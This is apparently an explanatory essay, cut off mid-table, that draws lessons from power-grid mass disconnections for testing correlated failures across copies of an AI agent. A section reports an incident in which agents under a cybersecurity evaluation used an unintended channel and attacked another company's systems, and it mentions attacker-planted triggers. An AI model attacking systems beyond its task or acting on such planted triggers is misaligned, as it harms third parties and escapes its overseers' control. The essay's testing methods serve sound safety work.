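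The correction after Blue Cut worked, but it covered only frequency. In both fires, the inverters wrongly acted at once on an unfiltered measurement. If engineers had searched in 2016 for every limit the inverters applied this way, they would probably have found the voltage problem a year earlier.

### Virginia: one side's retries and the other side's counter

In the third incident, two settings at different companies combined to create the trigger. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in Virginia, near a large cluster of data centres. The line's controls were set to reconnect it automatically, which restores supply quickly when a fault is temporary. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another voltage dip. The controls tried three times at each end of the line, with the first attempt at both ends simultaneously, and the voltage dipped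 six times in 82 seconds.

About 1,500 MW of load left the grid, all of it from data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* finds that the data centres switched themselves to backup power and that no utility equipment disconnected them. Many data centres can switch to backup power for a fraction of a second and then return, but about 1,260 MW left at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. Data-centre owners told NERC that some sites count voltage disturbances. Typically, three within one minute make such a site switch to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand.

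If the utility had spaced its reconnection attempts more than a minute apart, no one-minute window would have contained more than two dips, and a counter set to three would not have acted. The trigger therefore combined the utility's retry schedule with the data centres' counter, and neither company could have found it in its own records. NERC now advises utilities to consider such losses when they program automatic reconnection.

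The grid coped, with frequency peaking at 60.047 Hz, but operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage down. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by an engineer who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that no individual setting was wrong. According to the commentary, companies copied reference designs from campus to campus, and nobody coordinated the result with the utilities' reconnection schedules.

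American authorities have since begun to collect the missing records. In a May 2026 alert, NERC asks planners to obtain the settings of data centres' backup systems, including when and how they reconnect. After 3.8 GW tripped in a larger event in July 2026, the regional grid operator PJM began considering ride-through standards (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). In November, PJM and NERC submitted separate proposals to the federal regulator (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

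### What to look for in an agent's software

Most of these triggers have close equivalents in the software around an AI model. Someone who searches only for thresholds such as "cancel if the price falls by 5%" will miss them.

Counters are the most direct parallel. An agent's software commonly limits how many times it retries a failed request, and after several errors it may stop using a service or hand the task to a person. Suppose every copy retries after 30 seconds and gives up at the third failure. An outage of less than a minute would stop no copies, because each copy's third attempt comes 60 seconds after its first. A two-minute outage would stop every copy whose first attempt failed in the first minute. A test with a 20-second outage would therefore miss the problem. Limits on steps, spending or refused requests work the same way, and copies that started together on similar work may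 reach them together.

For each counter, the operator needs to know its limit, the period it covers, what resets it, and what happens when it reaches the limit. That last point determines how long a stoppage lasts. If a person must restart each of 10,000 copies, at one minute per copy, restoring the whole fleet takes about 167 hours of work.

Timers are easier to overlook because they can trigger without a fault. If an operator issues every copy a 90-day access credential on the same morning, all the credentials expire together. The list should also include timeouts, scheduled restarts, cooling-off periods and delays before a return to service. Copies that all wait exactly five minutes after a shared failure, for example, come back at the same time.

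A copy makes a measurement error when it mistakes a problem with its data source for a fact about the world. An empty reply from a stock database, for example, may mean that an item has sold out or that the query has failed. A copy that can't distinguish the two may cancel valid orders, much as the inverters reacted to a low frequency that did not exist. For every signal that can make a copy stop or reverse an action, the operator should ask what else could produce the same reading and how long the reading must last before the copy acts on it. Likely causes of false readings include old cached prices, web pages cut off halfway and wrong clock times.

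In a fleet of AI agents, the equivalent of a manufacturer default is a value set by an agent framework, a client library or a hosting service. The operator's programmers didn't write these values, so searching the company's own code won't find them. The remedy is to list the values in force in a running copy of the agent and to ask suppliers which other functions can stop or slow it. South Australia's experience suggests asking about specific functions, such as a count of repeated errors, because a general question about reliability may not reveal them.

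Written instructions for agents can be misread just as inverter standards can. A company policy may allow an agent to suspend an account when it suspects fraud. If a programmer or the model itself treats that permission as a duty, one faulty fraud signal could lead every copy to suspend accounts. An agent could also read a duty too loosely and treat an instruction to "remain available" as fulfilled if it answers every request with a promise to try later. Reviewers should mark each rule that leaves room for judgment and check what the copies do under it.

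The Virginia incident gives operators a reason to look for shared triggers outside their own software too. An agent's error counter may respond to a supplier's retry schedule, and the agent's retries may fill a similar counter in a bank's or shop's software. The POWER Magazine commentary calls on utilities to publish their reconnection schedules so data centres can adapt to them. Operators of agents can ask the same of the services they depend on, though I don't expect every supplier to answer.

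### Testing with repeated and distorted signals

Reading code and asking suppliers will not reveal every trigger, so the operator also has to try to set off the others in a test environment. The usual test, a single clean failure, is not enough, because the Australian turbines would have passed it.

To look for counters, the tester makes a service fail many times in quick succession and notes which failure changes the copy's behaviour. One run with 20 failures can reveal any limit below 20, if the failures all fall within the counting period. The tester then repeats the run with longer gaps. If a copy stops at the third failure with 25-second gaps but keeps working with 35-second gaps, the counting period is probably about a minute. The tester should keep observing after the service recovers, to see whether and how quickly the copy returns by itself, and whether its counter has gone back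 to zero.

The California investigation offers a good way to test for measurement errors. Substations had recorded the distorted voltage wave during the fault, and manufacturers played the recordings back into their inverters. One inverter model then displayed a frequency close to 57 Hz, which confirmed the explanation. NERC's grid simulations could not have produced this result because they could not represent the frequency error. An operator of AI agents can keep the actual replies from past outages, including late, incomplete and contradictory ones, and replay them to a copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts. Invented error messages are a weaker test because they are likely to be clearer than real ones.

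Replays cover only the kinds of disturbance that someone has recorded. Testers can cover more by altering the recordings, for example by delaying a reply, repeating it or cutting it off at different points. Even then, a clean result shows only that the copy withstood the signals used in the test.

### Small stoppages as early evidence

Large incidents often share a trigger with smaller ones that nobody has linked to them. Once the Californian operators knew what to look for, they found eleven faults between August 2016 and May 2017 during which solar output had dropped. The losses ranged from 30 MW to 1,178 MW, and a loss of 30 MW on its own would hardly prompt an investigation. Their monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds, so it may have missed shorter interruptions.

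An operator of agents can look for such cases by sorting stoppages by time instead of by customer or task. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 copies has a 1% chance of stopping in a given hour. If the stoppages are independent, there are fewer than two a minute on average, and a minute with ten or more should occur about once in ten weeks. Several such minutes in one week would suggest a shared trigger, even though each involved only a thousandth of the fleet. Busy hours also produce clusters, so the comparison should use the normal rate for that time of day.

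The logs need times accurate to the second, the last signal each copy received, and the state of its counters. Recording which copies received the same signal and kept working also helps. In South Australia, evidence from Waterloo's turbines, which had a limit of ten dips and stayed on through six, was as useful for identifying the cause as evidence from the turbines that stopped.

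## Checking whether one mass disconnection causes the next

Once an operator has found a shared trigger and estimated how much would disconnect, the next step is to check how the disconnection would change the signal that caused it. When solar inverters disconnect because the frequency is high, the loss of generation lowers the frequency, moving it away from the upper thresholds of the inverters still running. The danger is that the frequency falls too far, as in ENTSO-E's simulation, where it fell from 50.2 to 49.5 Hz. A disconnection that pushes the signal further in the same direction is worse, because each loss brings the remaining units closer to their thresholds. This happened in Spain in April 2025, when disconnections triggered by high voltage raised the voltage further.

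### A calculation for cascades

The push must also be large enough to use up another unit's margin, the distance between its present reading and its trip threshold. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, turn this into a calculation for plants that disconnect at high voltage. For each plant still running, they add up the voltage rises that the lost plants cause there and divide by the margin:

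score = (total voltage rise at the plant) / (margin of the plant)

A plant with a score of 1 or more joins the list of lost plants, and the calculation repeats until the list stops growing.

Suppose losing any one of three plants raises the voltage at the other two by 3 kilovolts (kV). Plant B has a margin of 2 kV and plant C a margin of 5 kV. Losing plant A gives B a score of 1.5, so B disconnects, while C scores only 0.6. With both A and B gone, C reaches 1.2 and disconnects too, which a check of one loss at a time would miss.

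The calculation covers only the second or so in which protection acts, and it counts only the voltage controls that can respond within that time.

Albustami and Taha compared the method with full simulations of 185 starting events on four test grids. It flagged all 55 events that made more plants disconnect within a second, and raised five false alarms. It was much less accurate about how far a cascade would go, predicting 264 disconnections that did not happen, nearly all of them in later rounds. An operator can therefore use it to check whether a second wave is possible, but needs a full simulation to estimate how many plants would disconnect.

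### Why losing solar plants can raise the voltage

Unlike frequency, voltage differs from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing any net work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when heavily loaded. On a mild day with lightly loaded lines, operators therefore need equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as power stations and large coils called shunt reactors.

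Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power at a fixed power factor, which means in constant proportion to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) for every 100 MW it delivers. If it halves its output, it also halves its absorption, even when the voltage is already too high. A plant that controls voltage absorbs more as the voltage rises.

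The plants shared this behaviour because of a rule that, according to industry associations quoted by pv Europe, barred renewable plants from taking part in voltage control. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

### Three losses in 21 seconds

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, power flows and voltages on the Iberian grid twice began to swing. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and connected more lines. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the expert panel's final report, these steps damped the swings but raised the voltage.

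At 12:32 the voltage on Spain's 400 kV network was still below 420 kV. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which at a power factor of 0.98 removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. Three large disconnections followed, as the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes:

| Time | Place | Generation lost |
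|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. The later losses removed more absorption. At 12:33:19 the generators in Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with those in the rest of Europe. Five seconds later the last link to France disconnected, and more than 50 million people were without power.

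The three losses add up to 2,010 MW. Counting from 12:32, Power Magazine puts the total at more than 2,500 MW, still below the 3,000 MW that the continental grid is designed to withstand. This fleet would therefore have seemed safe in an inventory that listed only megawatts of generation. The inventory would also have needed to list the reactive power that each plant absorbed.

It is less clear how directly each loss caused the next. Overvoltage protection typically acts within a few seconds at most, so the Granada loss alone probably did not disconnect the Badajoz plants 19 seconds later. Other causes kept raising the voltage in between. The last group followed within two seconds, which fits a cascade better. However, the trade journal Modern Power Systems reported that in October 2025 the panel still did not know why most of that group had disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released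 ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's later admission that some owners had no fault recordings and that its list of events may be incomplete.

Simulation can at least show whether the mechanism is strong enough. Albustami and Taha used an artificial grid with 2,000 nodes. None of the 57 runs on the original grid led to a collapse. They then made the grid resemble Spain's, for example by weakening its links to neighbouring areas and taking conventional power stations out of service. The 26 large wind and solar plants in the affected area started with a fall in output like the one in Spain. The most exposed plant had a margin of 1% of normal voltage.

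| Version of the simulation | Large plants lost before the area separates | Time of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 16 (3,209 MW) | 19 seconds |
| Lost plants' absorption stays in place | 6 (1,782 MW) | 55 seconds |
| Smallest margin is 4% instead of 1% | 1 (310 MW) | 82 seconds |
| Plants control voltage | none | no separation |
| No initial fall in output | none | no separation |

Keeping the absorption in place stopped the fast cascade after five plants had disconnected, but a growing oscillation later separated the area anyway. The model supports the mechanism but doesn't reproduce the events in Spain, because it lost generation faster and its voltage rose more slowly.

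### A thin margin, measured in the wrong place

Spain allowed the voltage on its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, whereas the limit in Portugal was 420 kV. Spanish plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At 435 kV, therefore, some plants had a margin of 5 kV before they were allowed to disconnect, and others had none.

Even these figures overstate the margin at Granada. The transformer's protection measured voltage on the 220 kV side, where a fixed transformer setting made it higher, relative to its normal value, than on the 400 kV side. The 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, which would have been acceptable in Portugal too. To find a unit's margin, an operator needs the reading that the unit acts on.

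Rooftop solar was even harder to observe. Grid operators had no production data for systems below 1 MW, but two inverter manufacturers voluntarily gave the panel aggregate data, pv magazine reports. The data showed a clear correlation between rises in transmission voltage and rooftop disconnections. Many rooftop systems are sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is acceptable, according to the energy news site Enlit.

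These disconnections also raised the voltage less directly. When a rooftop system disconnects, its neighbourhood draws more power from the grid. In parts of Spain, this left less power to send over long transmission lines, and the lighter load raised the voltage on those lines. Net demand on local networks grew by about 317 MW in the minute before the Granada loss. Rooftop disconnections caused some of this increase, but appliances also draw more power at higher voltage, and totals from two manufacturers are not enough to separate the two effects.

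### Different settings also did harm

The panel found no single cause for the blackout. The shared rule on power factor was one of several weaknesses, so the blackout is only partly an example of identical controllers acting together. Operators had connected only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity by 12:32, and they switched reactors by hand, which took too long. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time.

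The trip settings also varied. The panel found many that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants had thresholds below the required voltage, and some disconnected instantly, even during a brief spike. This unplanned variation made matters worse, because plants with low thresholds disconnected first and stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. When each loss pushes the signal towards the remaining thresholds, a gap between two thresholds helps only if it is larger than the rise caused by the earlier losses.

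### Why cutting off customers did not help

Spain and Portugal both had load shedding, which automatically cuts off customers when frequency falls too low. In this case the frequency fell because plants had disconnected at high voltage, and load shedding did not correct the high voltage.

Load shedding also started late. The first stages acted at about 12:33:19, when more than 2,500 MW of generation had been lost and the Iberian grid was already falling out of step. Disconnecting customers can also raise a voltage that is already too high, because it reduces the current on the lines. In Albustami and Taha's main run, load shedding cut 6.6 GW in half a second. The voltage at the wind and solar plants rose to as much as 131% of normal, and the ten plants that were still connected then disconnected, along with eight conventional generating units.

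EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) likewise warns that load shedding sometimes makes high voltage worse. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with a stake in who is blamed, paid for that review, but the panel reached a similar view of the defence plans. Both countries' schemes worked as designed, and the panel recommends new ones that also respond to fast changes in voltage.

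According to Power Magazine, Iberia still fell out of step in the panel's simulations with higher inertia, so more spinning machines alone would not have prevented this.

### Virginia's two waves

When data centres disconnect, the grid loses load instead of generation, but this can also raise the voltage. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a transmission line in northern Virginia pulled free of its fitting and caused a short circuit. The line's controls tried several times to reconnect it, as in the 2024 incident nearby. According to a timeline from the utility Dominion that accompanies *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), 2,970 MW of data-centre load left the grid at 07:56:33 and another 1,099 MW at 07:57:40.

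PJM attributes the second wave to the first. After a voltage dip, one group of data centres switched to backup power. The voltage then rose, and the high voltage made a second group do the same. On this account, checking only the lower voltage thresholds would have missed the second wave.

That explanation is preliminary. The last two attempts to reconnect the line came 15 and 10 seconds before the second wave, and Dominion concluded that the losses occurred "during the reclosing events". Further voltage dips may have contributed, perhaps through disturbance counters like those data-centre owners described after the 2024 incident. Voltage recordings from the sites that disconnected in the second wave could show whether they did.

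The published totals also differ. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but demand fell by 3,869 MW in Dominion's area and by 3,779 MW across PJM, which PJM rounds to 3,800 MW. Customers whose use changed for other reasons could account for a difference of 200 or 300 MW, but not for why PJM's demand had already fallen by the full 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, nearly a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. Neither company has explained this, so the size and timing of the second wave remain uncertain. About 3,800 MW is the better figure for the total because two separate measurements roughly match it.

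The Virginia grid recovered after protection systems disconnected several capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, and operators switched in reactors. Like the Spanish plants, the capacitor banks disconnected because of high voltage, but losing them lowered the voltage and moved it further from the levels at which other equipment would disconnect. The data centres returned within 30 minutes.

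Six days before the event, the federal regulator FERC had ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centres by the end of 2026. As of August, NERC planned for these to cover connection requirements and data about the sites, with standards for minimum ride-through to follow in 2027. If PJM is right about the second wave, the 2027 standards would need to cover high voltage as well as voltage dips.

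### Checking copies of an AI agent

For AI agents, the tester sets off one trigger in one copy and records how this changes the signals that other copies read, such as prices, response times and queue lengths. If a signal moves towards another copy's trigger, the tester compares the change with the remaining distance to that trigger. The tester then repeats the test with more copies, since small changes add up.

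One copy's action can trigger another's. If a copy sells after a price falls 5%, it pushes the price towards the 6% fall at which other copies sell. Buying instead would push the price back up.

Retries can have the same effect. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and copies send it 900. If a brief fault makes 20% of these fail and the copies immediately resend them, the service receives 1,080 a second and more requests fail. If the affected copies pause instead, it receives 720.

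Withdrawal is easier to miss because a copy that stops looks harmless. Suppose 100 copies share 4,000 open tasks equally, and each stops when it has more than 50. If 20 copies stop, the other 80 have exactly 50 tasks each and carry on, so a test that removed 20 copies would find nothing wrong. If 21 stop, 50 of the remaining 79 copies receive a fifty-first task and stop. Their tasks then pass to the last 29 copies, which also stop.

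Learned triggers have no recorded threshold, so the margin is unknown. Albustami and Taha put plants with unknown settings in a separate class and never certify them as safe, but their results for the other plants assume that these plants with unknown settings stay connected. An agent operator should also run the calculation assuming that the copies with unknown triggers stop.

Emergency measures need the same check. For example, a safeguard that shuts down slow copies shifts their tasks to other copies that may already be close to their limits.

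## Testing whether copies of one AI agent act together

No inventory like ENTSO-E's lists the triggers that a language model learns in training, so an operator can't look up how many copies share a trigger and may reasonably doubt that they share any. The comparison with inverters still helps an operator decide what to test, because it depends on a few assumptions that the operator can check.

### The argument, premise by premise

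The comparison depends on four premises: copies share whatever determines their behaviour, one signal can reach many of them at about the same time, nearly all of them then respond in the same way, and their combined response does harm.

Copies run on the same weights, the numbers that training fixes in a model. They differ in their context (the text a copy is working with), their memory of earlier work, and the random draws the model makes as it writes. These differences may matter more than the shared weights. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It reports an experiment that ran coding agents on four scientific tasks and varied the information they received, their reasoning, the instruction to check their answers, the time limit and the size of the model. Information had the largest effect, ahead of model size. Two copies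 with different information may therefore behave less alike than two models with the same information. But operators often write one set of guidance for a whole fleet, in which case the copies share much of their information as well as their weights.

The comparison with inverters is weakest for the signal, because copies of an agent usually work on different tasks and read different text. That difference matters much less when copies share a source, such as a code repository, a website, a news item, or a service that sends them all the same error message. An operator can list these sources and start testing there.

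Randomness offers further protection against copies acting together only if the model is reasonably likely to choose more than one action. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens. For each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token and draws one at random. Each copy draws independently, so two copies with exactly the same text can answer differently. But if a message makes the model 99.9% likely to cancel an order, about 9,990 of 10,000 copies cancel it, with a standard deviation of about three.

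Operators can raise a setting called temperature, which makes the probabilities of the options more even. With two options, a temperature of T turns odds of x to 1 into odds of x^(1/T) to 1. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 turns odds of 999 to 1 into about 100 to 1, so about 9,900 of 10,000 copies still cancel.

Randomness is more likely to keep copies from acting alike when an action follows many steps. A copy that reads files, runs programs and revises its plan makes thousands of random choices, and a small early difference can change the outcome. A trigger is therefore more likely to affect all copies alike if it prompts a quick decision, such as stopping or refusing, than if the decision follows an hour's work.

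Acting alike can also be beneficial. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* describes simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information about an asset's value, a larger share of copies kept the price closer to that value. Every copy then received the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high, along with instructions to trade on a lower one. When copies made up the whole market, the pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Because the copies were partly following instructions, the experiment is better evidence of how much damage a shared false signal can do than of how easily copies believe one.

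### How correlation widens the spread

Suppose an event reaches N copies, and each acts on it with probability p. Let r be the correlation between any two copies. It is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. On average Np copies act, and the spread around that average is:

variance = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The formula adds a variance of p(1 − p) for each copy and a covariance of r p(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the fraction of copies that act. This corresponds to the equation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* for the risk that remains however many agents take part.

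In the earlier example of 10,000 copies with p = 0.01, the average stays at 100 whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation changes a great deal:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number acting |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 10 |
| 0.001 | about 33 |
| 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | about 315 |
| 1 | about 995 |

A correlation of 0.01 between copies would be almost impossible to notice by comparing a few of them, but in this fleet it makes the standard deviation of the fraction that acts ten times as large as it would be if the copies were independent. At r = 0.1, that fraction varies as much as it would with only ten independent copies.

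Fleets with the same r can also have very different worst cases. In one fleet with r = 0.1, all 10,000 copies might act on about one event in 1,000, and about 90 might act on each of the others. In another, the probability of acting might vary smoothly between events. If it follows a beta distribution, a common model for varying probabilities, only about one event in 20,000 makes more than half the fleet act. An operator therefore needs to estimate r and also find the events on which nearly all copies act.

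### Measurements on repeated runs

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for failures that agents share because they run on the same or similar models. Their employer, the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, later said in *Scaling Sameness* that the concern was largely theoretical at the time. Several groups have since measured how closely repeated runs of one model agree.

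In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model they tested answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. They converted the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings) and compared them in pairs. The average similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request exceeded 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

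Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models for metaphors and found nearly the same average similarity within each model, 0.805. But they dispute what the number means, because two answers to one request share a topic and usually a length and tone, so they score high even if their ideas differ. In the original data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Neither group of researchers compared the models' answers with human ones.

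Even allowing for this criticism, the answers still cluster somewhat around the same ideas. In the newer data, 80.5% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Rewording the request also reduced the clustering, and the most effective wordings lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison with people in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models and 301 Americans twelve questions, such as "name any city in the world". Under some instructions, participants only had to answer. Under others, they could earn a reward for giving the same answer as another participant, or a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows the chance that two copies of one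 model, or two people, gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Copies of one model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other participant | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other participant | 27% | 4% |

When copies of a model were rewarded for choosing differently, many reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but they often chose the same obscure thing. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Raising the temperature or giving copies different personas reduced agreement, but even at extreme temperatures the models were worse than people at choosing differently. Telling copies to act differently is therefore an unreliable safeguard on its own.

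For tasks with a right answer, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most questions 64 times. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in success that comes from differences between questions. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is r in the formula above. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining documents. At r = 0.6, the success rate of even a very large fleet varies as much from question to question as that of fewer than two independent agents.

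These values are high partly because some questions are hard for every copy, and partly because every run used the same wording. A fleet whose agents do varied work should have a lower r.

Other experiments found much more variation between runs. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of their agents five times. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished the task and others didn't. That share ranged from 18% on astronomy questions to 72% on a task about RNA structure.

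*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated models' consistent errors from those that varied between runs, generally using at least 30 runs per question. The varying part grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions, even between shorter and longer runs on the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was less clear.

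The results are reasonably consistent. Copies agree far more than people do on short answers to identical questions, but they diverge over long tasks. None of these measurements used copies that were doing different work when the same event reached them, as they would be in a real fleet. The published values of r are therefore a good reason to test, but an operator can't simply adopt them.

### Misbehaviour in many copies at once

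Besides sharing errors, copies might start to misbehave together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson argues that this is a real danger. The concern is that something in a copy's context may lead it to pursue a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions, even though the model does not pursue that goal elsewhere. If one copy does this, Anderson argues, others are likely to follow, and a large group could change its behaviour suddenly.

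Anderson describes two ways copies of an agent could come to act together. The copies may pass ideas or behaviour to one another, or something in a shared environment, such as a laboratory's main code repository or a very popular website, may act as a common trigger for every copy that reads it.

The main evidence is an incident in which agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company's systems. They exchanged messages through an unintended channel, and one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. The incident supports the idea that behaviour spreads between copies, but it is weak evidence for a common trigger because the agents were in contact. It also doesn't provide a value for r, because calculating one would require knowing how many copies faced the same conditions and behaved properly.

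Anderson acknowledges that the agents may have been unusually receptive, since they were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The developer had also switched off monitoring for the evaluation and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. Outside investigations were still under way, and it wasn't clear how much alignment training the models had received. Such failures also have many possible explanations, and how strongly copies would be correlated depends on which explanation is right. Anderson considers these failures less risky than copies that secretly coordinate, but believes AI companies underestimate them.

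There is also evidence that misaligned ideas do not spread easily between agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) planted an idea in one agent's instructions and let it message others. Misaligned ideas, such as the dominance of AI over humans, generally spread less easily than benign ones, such as concern for the welfare of AI. They generally took hold among copies of Gemini 3 Flash but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Anderson accepts that research has so far found this kind of spread easy to mitigate, but suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. Hägele and colleagues also expect failures on long, difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Such varied failures make copies less likely to do the same harmful thing together.

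*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that agents tend to join what they perceive as the majority. A small number of adversarial agents could shift the opinion of a whole population, and the shift persisted after the manipulation stopped.

Whether misbehaviour spreads between copies therefore depends on the model and the idea. Anderson argues plausibly that a common trigger could set off misbehaviour in isolated copies, but does not measure this.

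### A test with many copies and many events

Suppose the operator of a shop's 10,000 copies of an AI agent wants to know whether they might all cancel orders at once. The test begins with isolated copies in a simulation that has no access to real accounts.

The operator first chooses an action that a program can count, such as cancelling an order within ten minutes of an event. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can express the same idea in different words, or use similar words despite reasoning differently, so counting actions is safer than comparing texts. A program is also a safer judge than another copy of the same model because, as Gradient Institute warns, a judge with the same blind spots can miss the model's errors.

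The events should come from sources that the copies share, such as error messages, supplier notices, news items and changes to the instructions. The operator adds recordings from past outages, altered versions of them, and some ordinary events for comparison. The operator then inserts each event into several real tasks from the logs, at different stages and in different wordings, because giving every copy an identical prompt would probably exaggerate how similarly the copies act.

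Testing is best started with many events and few copies per event. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, using more tasks with fewer repeats gives a more precise average success rate. In their example, the standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each. The same approach helps find rare triggers, because a test can only reveal triggers that are among its events.

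Testing ten copies on each of 3,000 events takes 30,000 runs. If copies act independently and each cancels 1% of the time, three or more of the ten will cancel on only about one event in 9,000. Even three cancellations on the same event therefore justify a closer look, and an event that makes 90% of copies cancel will almost always stand out.

The operator then repeats each suspicious event with perhaps 200 new copies. If nearly all of them cancel, regardless of their context or the message's wording, the fleet has a common trigger. Changing one feature of the message at a time, such as its sender or a price, can show which feature triggers the cancellations. If copies agree only when they have the same context, their varied work protects the fleet until they all do the same job, for example at the end of the month.

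The first round of runs also gives an estimate of r. For each event, the operator calculates the fraction of copies that acted, and then the variance v of these fractions across events. Some of this variance is chance, because ten copies rarely match an event's true probability exactly. With m copies per event, the following formula removes that part:

r = [m v / (p(1 − p)) − 1] / (m − 1)

The correction is essential for rare actions. With ten copies per event and p = 0.01, independent copies produce a v of about 0.00099, which is a tenth of p(1 − p). Without the correction, the operator would take this to mean r = 0.1 and expect a standard deviation of 315 instead of 10. A reliable estimate may also need more than ten copies per event. In experiments by Mustahsan and colleagues, the estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

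Finally, the operator repeats part of the test while letting the copies message each other, to check whether behaviour spreads between them. This round should include stressful events, such as outages, because in Nagaraj and Lee's model, copies that defer more to one another under stress become correlated even without a shared shock.

### What a clean result cannot rule out

If none of the 3,000 events makes most of the copies act, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 events of the kind tested would do so. This limit comes from a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of events tested. A fleet that meets 50 such events a day could still meet a trigger about every 20 days.

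This limit doesn't cover kinds of events that nobody thought to include, or a phrase that an attacker has planted as a trigger, which a random search would almost certainly miss. It also doesn't cover the effects of long histories. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction than it did at the start, so a copy that has been running for weeks may have triggers that a fresh copy lacks.

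Gradient Institute recommends moving from simple simulations to realistic but isolated tests, then to a limited pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. If an event makes every copy stop, a pilot can reveal this when only 100 copies are running instead of 10,000. During full use, Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement among copies in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. The operator should also repeat the test after any change to the model, the shared instructions or the tools, starting with the events on which the most copies acted.

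Even a thorough test covers only the copies that the operator controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. In open environments, according to the report, failures appear at the scale of the whole population. A shop can test its own 10,000 copies, but its bank, suppliers and competitors may run the same model with other instructions. If the trigger lies in the model's weights, their copies may respond to the same news item in the same minute.

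## Working out what AI agents acting together would overload

Suppose tests have shown that one event makes about 1,000 copies of an AI agent ask a person for help. Whether that does harm depends on how much the surrounding system can absorb at once, which is its reserve. Europe's grid operators plan around a single reserve figure, but the operator of an AI fleet may have to work out several, because the copies can burden different systems, such as a team of reviewers, a payment service, a market or a street.

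For each of these, the operator asks how much arrives at once, how fast the system can handle it, and what happens in the meantime.

| Limit | What arrives | Handling rate | What happens meanwhile |
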